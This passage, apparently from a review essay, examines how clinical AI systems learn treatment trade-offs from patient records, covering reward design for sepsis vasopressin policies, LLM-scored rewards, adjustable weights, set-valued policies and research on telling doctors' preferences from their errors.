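X prevents three deaths and causes eight more cases of dialysis. If a death counts as 100 units, the recommendation switches when a case of dialysis counts as 300/8 = 37.5 units. More records would make the estimates of deaths and dialysis cases more precise, but they would not show whether a case of dialysis should count as 25 units or 50.

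Developers often add smaller rewards along the way for a technical reason. A single reward at the end of a stay gives little indication of which of the many decisions mattered. Riachi and colleagues cite a proof that such additions leave the best policy unchanged if they have this form:

*γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ can be any score of the patient's condition, such as an estimate of the chance of survival. The score falls when the patient deteriorates and rises again on recovery, so the added rewards largely cancel out. Added rewards of other forms may change what the policy aims for, even if the developer included them only to speed up learning.

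### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study of this kind concerns septic shock. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and they disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

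The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The policy also tended to start vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for doctors). The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the policy.

*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study, lists the points in the reward function. Each hour of survival added 1 point and death subtracted 20. A fall in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, added 3, as much as three hours of survival. Lower lactate, a recovery in blood pressure and a lower dose of norepinephrine added 1 each. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same survival score as one who dies after 44 hours, since 44 − 20 = 24.

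As listed, the points reward improvement without penalising deterioration, so a patient who gets worse and then recovers could outscore one who was stable throughout. The point for reducing norepinephrine may also favour vasopressin almost automatically, because vasopressin partly replaces norepinephrine. That could be one reason the policy recommended vasopressin so often.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the components of the reward equally, the results were no longer statistically significant. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 also weakened the link with mortality, to an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). The discount factor acts as a trade-off weight too, because the penalty for a death 48 hours away is 12.3 points at 0.99 and only 1.7 at 0.95.

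*ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, calls the mortality benefit higher than expected, because randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval that includes no effect. It adds that timing may still matter, which a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is designed to test. In that trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until that dose reaches 0.4. The trial compares two simple thresholds, so even a clear result for early vasopressin would not show that the learned policy is better than either.

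Work in 2026 still relied mainly on past records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 patients improved on doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. Doctors' practice varies more in such cases, which should give a system more comparisons to learn from, but complex patients may differ too much from one another for those comparisons to help much.

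Sivaraman and colleagues also gave 228 critical care physicians advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led them to choose it 31.8% of the time. This suggests that doctors can improve on poor advice, at least in an experiment.

### A reward learned from discharge summaries

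A developer could learn the reward from written accounts of how patients fared instead of choosing points by hand. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each patient's discharge summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. It also rated how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment.

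Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better stay a higher total reward, using the same exponential choice rule that developers use to tune language models. Pairs counted for more if their scores were further apart and their summaries more relevant. The reward function assigns a reward to each four-hour step based on the patient's state and the doses of fluids and vasopressors. They then used this function to learn a policy with offline reinforcement learning.

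Tan and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on survival alone by measuring how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, adjusting for how ill patients were at the start. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that distance.

| Outcome | Narrative reward | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | 62% higher | 65% higher |
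| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer |
| Time until shock resolved | 7.8 hours longer | 5.1 hours longer |

The pattern was similar, though mostly weaker, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations. The two recovery measures are weaker evidence than they appear, because both count time on vasopressors as time not yet recovered. When a doctor gives vasopressors readily, the treatment differs more from a policy that uses them sparingly, and the patient scores worse on both measures by definition.

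The method still requires choosing weights, because the prompt given to the language model defines the scale. A good recovery scores 5, survival with new permanent dialysis usually scores 3, and death after a long decline scores 2. If each point counts equally, dialysis is two-thirds as bad as such a death, which is enough to favour drug Y in the example above. The learned reward doesn't have to keep that exact ratio, but training pushes the rewards for two stays further apart when their scores differ more.

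Some other scores on the scale are also debatable. A sudden, possibly avoidable death scores 1, lower than a slow, expected one, so the score seems to reflect the care more than the result for the patient. A move to hospice care usually scores 3, even if the patient wanted it.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.910 and 0.917, respectively). The clinicians and the model used the same scale, so their agreement shows that the model applied it as the clinicians did, but is little evidence that the scale is right. The summaries were also written by clinicians, whose views of what counts as a good recovery can affect the reward.

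### Colon cancer and partly verifiable answers

The outcomes that matter most in colon cancer can take years to appear. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* uses a reward that a system can calculate immediately. Its data cover 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, with 142 held back for testing. A language model starts with a one-line summary of a patient, requests facts from the record, and has five turns to recommend a first treatment.

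The model being trained makes eight attempts for each training patient. A second model, GPT-5.2, compares each attempt with the oncologist's documented decision and gives up to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the drugs and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.4 if the model being trained never makes a recommendation and minus 0.2 if it breaks the required format. Training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

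The best version raised the average reward of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 0.34 to 0.61. GPT-5.2, a much larger model that newer ones have since outperformed, scored 0.51 on the same task. About two-thirds of the trained model's lead comes from the penalty GPT-5.2 received for cases it didn't finish within five turns.

Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases and averaged 2.9 out of 5 for their choice of drugs, while the trained model averaged 3.4. These scores measure agreement with whoever treated the patient, so the model's higher average doesn't establish that it chooses better than oncologists. The model had trained on 665 decisions from the same hospital system and may simply have learned local habits. Although the study uses reinforcement learning, its reward makes it closer to imitation than to training on outcomes.

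The judge's reward also does not account for doses, an important part of the trade-off between benefit and harm, because the records do not list doses consistently. An oncologist who reduces the dose of the usual drugs to spare a frail patient side effects therefore gets the same score as one who prescribes the full dose.

### Clinician practice phenotypes

According to the colon cancer study, records pooled from many clinicians may not represent any single expert's policy. The study proposes the term "clinician practice phenotype" for a recurring pattern in how a clinician or group of clinicians gathers information, interprets it and chooses treatment for comparable patients. A larger dataset may therefore contain more phenotypes as well as more patients.

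In a preliminary check, the researchers compared results for the three oncologists with the most test patients (47, 33 and 23). The trained model's average reward was 0.63, 0.55 and 0.64 for the three groups, but its advantage over GPT-5.2 did not detectably vary. The oncologists had treated different patients, so the researchers do not claim to have found phenotypes.

Even a well-established phenotype could reflect either preference, as with Doctor B, or error, as with Doctor C. Comparing their patients' outcomes would not distinguish preference from error if both doctors left the same kinds of patients untreated.

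## Leaving the trade-off open for the user to set

A developer can also build a system that estimates what each treatment would do and has a person supply the trade-off weight, so the developer doesn't have to decide what doctors want. Records of past patients can help with the estimates, but Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that data alone cannot determine what to optimise.

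The best argument for this division is that it corrects errors in doctors' risk estimates without overriding their preferences, and nobody has to work out from the records which doctors were mistaken. Suppose doctors A, B and C all see an accurate estimate that their patient has a 20% risk of disease, and each applies their own weight. A (*k* = 7) still treats, and B (*k* = 3) still does not. C, who also has a *k* of 7 but had misread the risk as 8%, now treats.

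Developers can separate the two steps in several ways. The table shows what each would display for this patient if reasonable people's weights range from 3 to 7.

| Form | Display for the 20% patient |
|---|---|
| Risk estimate with an adjustable threshold | 20% risk; treat if a missed case is more than 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment |
| Decision curve | Nothing about this patient, only whether the risk model is worth using at weights from 3 to 7 |
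| Policy that takes the weight as an input | "Treat" if the user enters 7, "do not treat" if the user enters 3 |
| Set-valued policy | Both options |

### Adjustable thresholds

The 4 in the first row is the weight at which the treatment threshold is a 20% risk. Seeing this, a doctor only has to decide whether their own weight is above or below 4, which is easier than naming an exact number.

Antibiotics provide a test with real data. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, studied 15,806 specimens from women in Boston with urinary tract infections. Doctors have to prescribe days before the laboratory results arrive. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to work, but overusing them spreads resistance. The laboratory later tested each specimen against all four common drugs, so the researchers knew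 whether each drug would have worked, including the ones nobody prescribed. They used this reward:

reward = *ω* × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − *ω*) × (1 if the drug is not broad-spectrum)

They then learned a separate policy for each of several values of *ω* and compared the policies with doctors on 3,941 later specimens.

| | Ineffective prescriptions | Broad-spectrum prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
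| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy with more weight on effectiveness | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy with less weight on effectiveness | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies did better than the doctors on both measures, though some doctors may have had reasons for their choices that neither measure covers, such as a patient's allergy. Per 100 infections, the second policy results in 1.8 more ineffective prescriptions and 29.5 fewer broad-spectrum ones than the first. The first is therefore better only for someone who considers an ineffective prescription more than about 16 times as bad as a broad-spectrum one. A hospital could choose between the policies without knowing how its doctors had been weighing the two kinds of prescription.

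### Decision curves

A decision curve helps developers judge a risk model before anyone has agreed on a weight. It plots the model's net benefit across a range of thresholds:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives/*k*) / number of patients

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. For every 100 men, it leads to 4 useful biopsies and 9 unnecessary ones. With a *k* of 9, its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100 men, which is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies.

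| Weight (*k*) | Threshold | Net benefit of the test, per 100 men | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 |

Someone with a *k* of 19 should skip the test and offer everyone a biopsy, while someone with a *k* of 9 or 4 should use it. If one model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable weight, a hospital can adopt it without deciding which weight is right.

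The curve does not determine the weight, and Vickers and colleagues describe it as a research tool, not one for use with individual patients. Somebody also has to decide which weights are reasonable. Their example chart stops at a threshold of 20% because they think nobody should demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy, so it omits B's threshold of 25%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds up to 95% but interprets only those from 5% to 30%, which correspond to weights from 19 down to about 2.3.

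A threshold can also hide a mistake about the treatment because, as Vickers and colleagues explain, it usually reflects both how well the treatment works and how bad each harm is. The doctor in the earlier example, who believed a drug did twice as much good as it does, would set her threshold too low, and the system would treat her error as a preference. Developers can avoid this by estimating the drug's effect separately and asking the doctor only how bad each harm is.

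### Policies that take the weight as an input

Training a separate policy for every weight takes a lot of computation when treatment involves many decisions. A developer can instead train one policy that takes the weight as an input alongside the patient's state. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual method. For each episode (one run through the task), the training algorithm draws new weights and uses them to combine the outcomes into one score. The policy should then learn which actions suit which weights.

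The weights can also come from the patient. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) converts a patient's answers to a questionnaire into a preference score, *H*, at each stage of treatment:

utility = Φ(*H*) × efficacy + (1 − Φ(*H*)) × toxicity

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A patient with an *H* of 0 weights efficacy and toxicity equally, and one with an *H* of 1 weights efficacy about 5.3 times as heavily.

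The evidence from real records is limited. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained three adjustable policies on intensive care records to balance survival against a shorter stay. They consider the best one promising, but with 90% of the weight on survival, its estimated value of 0.899 had a confidence interval 0.768 wide. By a second estimation method, a policy trained only on equal weights did better whenever survival had at least 80% of the weight. Another fixed policy scored 0.883 at every weight by the first method, so a high score across all weights is little evidence that a policy responds to them properly.

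### Sets of treatments

Lizotte and colleagues reverse the usual procedure by finding, for each treatment, the range of preferences that makes it a good choice. In the dialysis example, the ranges for drugs X and Y meet at 37.5 units of harm, so a patient who would say "about 35" can see that a small change in preference would change the recommendation.

A set-valued policy returns every option that is best under some reasonable weight. With weights from 3 to 7, it recommends treatment when the risk is above 25%, recommends no treatment when the risk is below 12.5%, and returns both options in between.

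Lizotte and Laber (2016) point out in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* that weighted sums can leave out good compromises. Suppose one drug scores 9 for relieving symptoms and 1 for avoiding side effects, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4.9 on both. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two drugs scores at least 5, so the third is never chosen, although many patients might want it. Their method can keep such a drug among the options. It also allows preferences to change between decisions, since patients may feel differently about side effects once they have had them.

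*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) uses the smallest clinically meaningful difference in each outcome instead of trade-off weights. Its rule recommends a single treatment if that treatment is meaningfully better on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it returns both. The rule is less helpful when the outcomes always conflict. If a difference of 5 percentage points matters for both missed disease and unnecessary treatment, it returns both options for every patient with a risk between 5% and 95%.

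Some set-valued policies address uncertainty rather than values. The policies in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) return treatments that are nearly as good as the best one under a single reward function. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) propose policies that return the treatments that can't be confidently ruled out as the best using the data. They applied one of their methods to 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment with six possible hormone doses. The method returned several acceptable doses for most patients, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries.

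More data would tend to shrink a set of treatments that reflects uncertainty, but it would not resolve a disagreement about values. Even if everyone knew that our patient's risk was exactly 20%, both options would remain for weights from 3 to 7. The display should therefore show the doctor why it lists more than one treatment.

### Learning from overrides

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed a system that learns from whether clinicians accept, modify or reject its recommendations. When a clinician disagrees, the system assigns a probability to each possible explanation. Changing the recommendation but keeping the same class of drug suggests missing information or genuine disagreement, while replacing the whole plan suggests a local protocol or a lack of confidence. The system also uses the clinician's past overrides, other clinicians' responses and any reason the clinician selects.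 If information was missing, developers should add it to the patient's recorded state.

This may not protect Doctor B. The system estimates a clinician's capability from how well its current reward function predicts their choices. If that function reflects a *k* of 7, B's choices will fit it poorly, so B will appear less capable and have less influence on later versions. Comparing B with colleagues has the same effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that a rejection is more likely to reflect a lack of skill if 85% of highly capable clinicians accept the same recommendation. They acknowledge that the system would amplify a bias shared by the clinicians it rates most capable.

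As a safeguard, they propose checking the trained model against patient outcomes and starting again if the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes. They add that this check requires careful causal analysis and that records often miss outcomes when patients get care elsewhere. The proposal grew out of work at a company called Altitude, but they report no results yet.

Singh and colleagues designed the system for value-based care, which pays for results rather than for each visit or procedure. They prefer contracts that pay when a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. This removes the incentive to refer patients just for the money. But their reward function includes the contract, so the system may learn to favor whatever the contract pays for. If the target were a systolic pressure below 140, a fall from 142 to 138 would earn the payment,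 while a fall from 190 to 145 would earn nothing.

Singh and colleagues describe a further danger. Suppose an organisation has taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians reject referral recommendations, so the system stops making them. After that, nobody can accept one and show that it was useful. The override rate falls, which looks like success, while some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse. Singh and colleagues suggest checking the system's recommendations against guidelines to find any that are missing, and occasionally reintroducing those it has stopped making.

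### Systems that adapt to each doctor

A system that learns each doctor's weight from their behaviour will also learn their errors. Doctor C's past decisions look like those of someone with a *k* of 2.2, so a system adapted to C would advise against treating the 20% patient. C would then have a second opinion that seemed independent but came from C's own misreading.

Asking C for a weight directly should give 7, but C could still undo the correction. If the system seems to C to recommend treatment too often, C may lower the weight until the advice feels right, and any value below 4 would be enough for this patient. Asking C about the harms before showing any advice would make this less likely.

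C may also have information that the system lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. At most values of a standard risk score, doctors' admission decisions helped predict which patients with that score would have serious problems. Doctors therefore need a way to adjust the risk estimate as well as the weight. Otherwise, C could account for a patient who looks unusually well only by lowering *k*, and that setting might carry over to the next patient.

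### Defaults, time and the choice of outcomes

An adjustable system needs a default weight, and people often keep the default. If it is 7 and nobody changes it, the system will recommend treatment for every patient with a risk between 12.5% and 25%, including B's patients. In the earlier example where 70% of doctors shared A's weight, this has the same effect as always taking the majority action. A hospital should therefore examine the default as carefully as a fixed reward function.

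Busy clinicians are also unlikely to set a slider for every patient. Singh and colleagues say that even 10 seconds of structured input would be intolerable for clinicians who handle dozens of recommendations an hour. They cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. Lizotte and colleagues say that finding out people's preferences accurately can be difficult and slow.

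But most patients may not need a slider. At a risk of 5% or 40%, the advice is the same for every weight from 3 to 7, so the system only has to ask about patients whose risk falls in between. For them, it could show the break-even weight and leave the decision to the doctor and patient, so it wouldn't need a default weight. Developers would still need to test whether this works on a busy ward.

The hardest objection is that a risk estimate already reflects a choice about which outcomes count. In the prostate example, only high-grade cancer counts as disease, so a biopsy that finds low-grade cancer is a false positive. Doctors have good reasons for this, but a patient who wants to know about any cancer cannot express that preference by moving the threshold. Similarly, the fertility study aimed to increase the number of follicles, which is not the same as increasing the chance of having a baby.

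Copying doctors and writing a fixed reward function also have this problem, so the problem is a weak reason to prefer either and a better reason to predict several outcomes and show them separately. If a model predicts deaths but not dialysis, no setting of the trade-off will let a patient choose drug Y to avoid dialysis.

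## Whether preference can be told from error in the records

IRL, pruning and grouping require knowing why past doctors disagreed, but a system with an adjustable trade-off does not. Theorists have proved that no number of decision records is enough to tell preference from error without further assumptions. Other researchers have worked out which assumptions would help.

### Any goal can fit the records

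Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever turns the person's goal into behaviour, including all of their biases. A planner and a reward function explain a person's policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more data would not help separate the reward function from the planner.

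1. Take any policy and any reward function, even one that has nothing to do with what the person wants.
2. Define a planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it receives.
3. This planner and this reward function together explain the behaviour perfectly.
4. The same construction works for every reward function, so the behaviour rules none of them out.

No policy based on such records is safe, because for any policy, some goal that fits the records would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

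The same problem arises with ordinary planners, not just the contrived one in this proof. Doctor C, for example, has a *k* of 7 and judges every risk at 40% of its true size. A doctor who judges every risk at a fraction *b* of its true size treats when *bp* > 1/(1 + *k*), that is, when the true risk *p* exceeds 1/[*b*(1 + *k*)]. C's records can show at most that C treats when the true risk exceeds 31.25%. This fixes *b*(1 + *k*) at 3.2, but many combinations of *b* and *k* give that number.

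| Trade-off weight (*k*) | Judged risk as a share of true risk (*b*) | Judged risk needed to treat | True risk needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 100% | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 31.25% |
| 7 | 40% | 12.5% | 31.25% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.25% | 31.25% |

All four doctors make the same decision for every patient, so we cannot tell them apart from their records. Watching them on another ward would not help if they misread risks there in the same way.

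### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure leads to absurd answers.

1. A program that contains a person's planner and reward function needs only one more short step to produce the person's policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
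2. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that program. Perhaps the doctor has no goal and just follows the policy. Perhaps the doctor's only goal is to perform exactly these actions, or the doctor hates performing them and always picks the worst option.
3. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. A reasonable explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The policy does not contain this information, so a reasonable explanation is probably longer.

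The first three steps assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as picking the highest-scoring action, take little code. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments.

They also prove that reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore cannot be used to tell a doctor who wants patients to live and chooses fairly well from one who wants them to die and chooses badly. The composite-outcome method has a similar ambiguity when two outcomes always conflict.

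Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Assuming that doctors want their patients to do well rules out the absurd explanations, such as that doctors want their patients to die.

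But it does not help with C, because all four doctors in the table want their patients to do well. A preference for simplicity would probably favour the first row, which has no bias to specify, but that row is wrong about C.

The reasoning behind a choice may also help tell preference from error. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, whose opponent Bob is betting as if his hand were stronger. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her call fits both of these opposite goals, but someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which one she had. A risk estimate that a doctor wrote down before deciding would be similar evidence.

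### Two ways to excuse any decision

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when records can prove that a decision-maker misjudges risks. He assumes that decision-makers maximise expected utility, which here means choosing the option with the lowest expected harm, weighing harms by their own values. They may have information that the researcher cannot see. He says they make systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted values and private information could justify their choices under accurate beliefs about risk.

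When a doctor decides which emergency patients to test for a heart attack, researchers see results only for the patients who were tested, a problem known as selective labels. Rambachan proves that in either of two situations, researchers then cannot test whether the doctor makes mistakes.

In the first, every recorded characteristic may affect the doctor's values. A doctor who tests many patients with chest pain and few with breathlessness may use a different *k* for each group. If the doctor could have had some useful private information, a separate weight for every kind of patient can justify any pattern of testing.

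In the second case, the missing results could take any value. The doctor's private information may then have been perfect, meaning that none of the untested patients was having a heart attack.

### A test for misranked patients

Rambachan deals with the first problem by assuming that some characteristics change beliefs about risk but not values, which is called an exclusion restriction. For the second, he uses quasi-random assignment. If patients are assigned to doctors by chance, one doctor's results put limits on what another missed.

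An invented doctor, D, tests 50 of every 100 patients with chest pain and finds 2 heart attacks, so 4% of the tests are positive. D also tests 20 of every 100 patients who are breathless but have no pain, and finds 4 heart attacks. A colleague who sees the same mix of patients tests 80 of every 100 breathless ones and finds 16, so at least 16 in every 100 breathless patients are having a heart attack. D finds 4 of these, so at least 12 of the 80 breathless patients D doesn't test, or 15%, are having one.

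D must have believed that each tested patient's risk was above the threshold for testing. If D's beliefs are accurate, the average risk among tested patients must also be above the threshold, so the threshold can be no higher than 4%. By the same reasoning, D's decisions not to test some breathless patients imply a threshold of at least 15%, and no threshold meets both conditions. If *k* is how many times worse a missed heart attack is than an unnecessary test, D's decisions about chest pain imply a *k* of at least 24, and those about breathlessness imply a *k* of at most 5.7.

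Nothing else D knew about the patients' risks can explain this pattern. But the conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction, because D may have had a good reason to weigh the harms differently for breathless patients. To choose such a restriction, Rambachan suggests following the usual practice in the field, relying on a social or legal rule about what should not matter, or trying several restrictions and reporting how the results change.

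Relying on a rule changes what counts as a mistake. If a hospital decides that insurance status must not affect the weight, a doctor who deliberately tests fewer uninsured patients may be counted as mistaken without misjudging anyone's risk.

Doctor C would pass the test, because C underestimates every risk by the same proportion and so still ranks patients correctly. The test can only detect doctors who misjudge some patients more than others. Rambachan's method for describing mistaken beliefs has the same limit, since it compares errors between groups and cannot measure an error that applies equally to everyone.

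### Judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City, who decide which defendants to release before trial. Under the city's system, they are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Researchers can see whether released defendants appeared, but not whether detained ones would have. The test therefore finds that a judge misranks defendants if some released group failed to appear more often than some detained group possibly could have.

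In his 2022 working paper, Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total. A statistical model trained on the decisions of other judges sorted the defendants into ten levels of risk. Defendants were assigned to judges largely by rota, so the outcomes of those released by lenient judges could be used to limit estimates of how risky the detained defendants were.

At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes, even if their values could depend on a defendant's race and age. The figure was 24% if values could depend on race alone, and 32% if they could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. These are lower bounds because a judge can make mistakes and still pass the test. The judges who failed made their largest misrankings among the defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risks. Their beliefs about risk appeared to differ too little between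 these two groups.

Rambachan also simulated having an algorithm replace the judges who failed. When it took over only the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases, it did at least as well as the judges for every trade-off he tried, and up to 20% better for some. When it took over all their cases, it did up to 25% worse for some trade-offs. These figures compare worst-case estimates, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. One likely reason for the difference is that the judges had useful private information about the remaining cases. This suggests that a clinical system should overrule doctors only where the evidence of misranking is strong.

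### Whether the test carries over to medicine

The decision to test a patient for a heart attack has the same structure as a release decision, and Rambachan uses it as an example. Emergency departments may also assign patients to doctors more or less by time of arrival. But the exclusion restriction is harder to defend in medicine, because age, for example, affects both the risk of disease and the harm of treatment. Older patients are more likely to develop a blood clot, but also more likely to bleed if they take a blood thinner.

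Patients' unrecorded wishes can also look like a doctor's error. In Rambachan's framework, private information can affect what doctors believe about the risk, but not how they weigh the harms. If breathless patients often refused the test and nobody recorded the refusals, D would appear to have misranked them.

Treatment also differs from testing because it can change the outcome. A drug may prevent the event being studied, whereas a test doesn't affect whether the patient was having a heart attack. The working paper extends the framework to treatment decisions, but researchers then need limits on what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. They again can't test for mistakes without an exclusion restriction and informative limits.

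Each of the 25 judges had heard at least 5,000 cases. Few doctors make that many similar decisions in five years, so a test of individual doctors would miss more mistakes.

### Uncertain decisions reveal more about values

Even if researchers assume that doctors judge risks correctly, they learn more about the doctors' values from uncertain decisions than from obvious ones, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. If a patient is certainly having a heart attack, doctors with a *k* of 3 and a *k* of 7 both treat. Their decisions differ only when the patient's risk is between 12.5% and 25%.

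Laidlaw and Russell work with the treatment threshold, 1/(1 + *k*). To estimate it within a margin *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* of missing that margin, it is enough to observe this many decisions:

number of decisions = log(2/*δ*) / (*dε*)

Here *d* is the density of patients near the threshold, so *dε* is the share of patients within the margin on each side of it. Suppose we want to estimate Doctor A's threshold of 12.5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 2% of A's patients lie within the margin on each side, about 185 decisions are enough. If only 0.2% do, it takes about 1,850. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough. Even a margin of 2 points leaves A's *k* anywhere from about 5.9 to 8.5.

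Uncertainty also helps researchers when a doctor errs by ignoring some of the available information. For example, a doctor in a busy emergency department might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If researchers know this, they can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and estimate the threshold as before. If they don't know what the doctor ignored, they can often still recover the weight, but they need more recorded decisions and further technical assumptions.

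But this imperfect doctor judges the risk correctly from whatever information they use, and C does not, so C's *k* would still come out as 2.2. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the true risks are known, which they say is rare in practice.

Laidlaw and Russell's approach can lead to the opposite conclusion from Rambachan's. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients above a risk of 12.5% and uninsured patients only above 25%. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a separate weight for each group. This would give a *k* of 7 for insured patients and 3 for uninsured ones, and the difference might be evidence of discrimination. A researcher who assumed that insurance does not affect the doctor's values would instead conclude that the doctor underestimates the risks of uninsured patients. The data fit both conclusions equally well.

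### How much the record would have to be missing

Something the clinician noticed but did not record can also easily change a borderline decision. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much unrecorded information would be needed to justify clinicians' decisions.

In one example, doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose badly a quarter of the time. An analyst who trusts the doctors could instead conclude that they chose well and that the dataset omits the reason for their choices. Benac and colleagues assume that the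 clinicians are nearly optimal.

1. Fit a single reward function to all the decisions with ordinary IRL, using only the recorded information.
2. Keep this reward function fixed. For each patient, add adjustments that make particular treatments more or less attractive in particular states, and penalise large adjustments. The method looks for small adjustments that make the decisions appear nearly optimal.

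The average size of the adjustments is the measure of how much information may be missing. It does not reveal what that information was.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated chemotherapy decisions for brain tumours and real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. They hid different amounts of information from the method. Accuracy in the table is the share of decisions that the fitted policy matched.

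| Information available to the method | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all except one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
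| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew when useful information was missing and barely changed when the extra measurements predicted little. In the simulation, they were also largest around the months when ordinary IRL made the most errors. Their size could help a hospital choose which decisions to ask its clinicians about.

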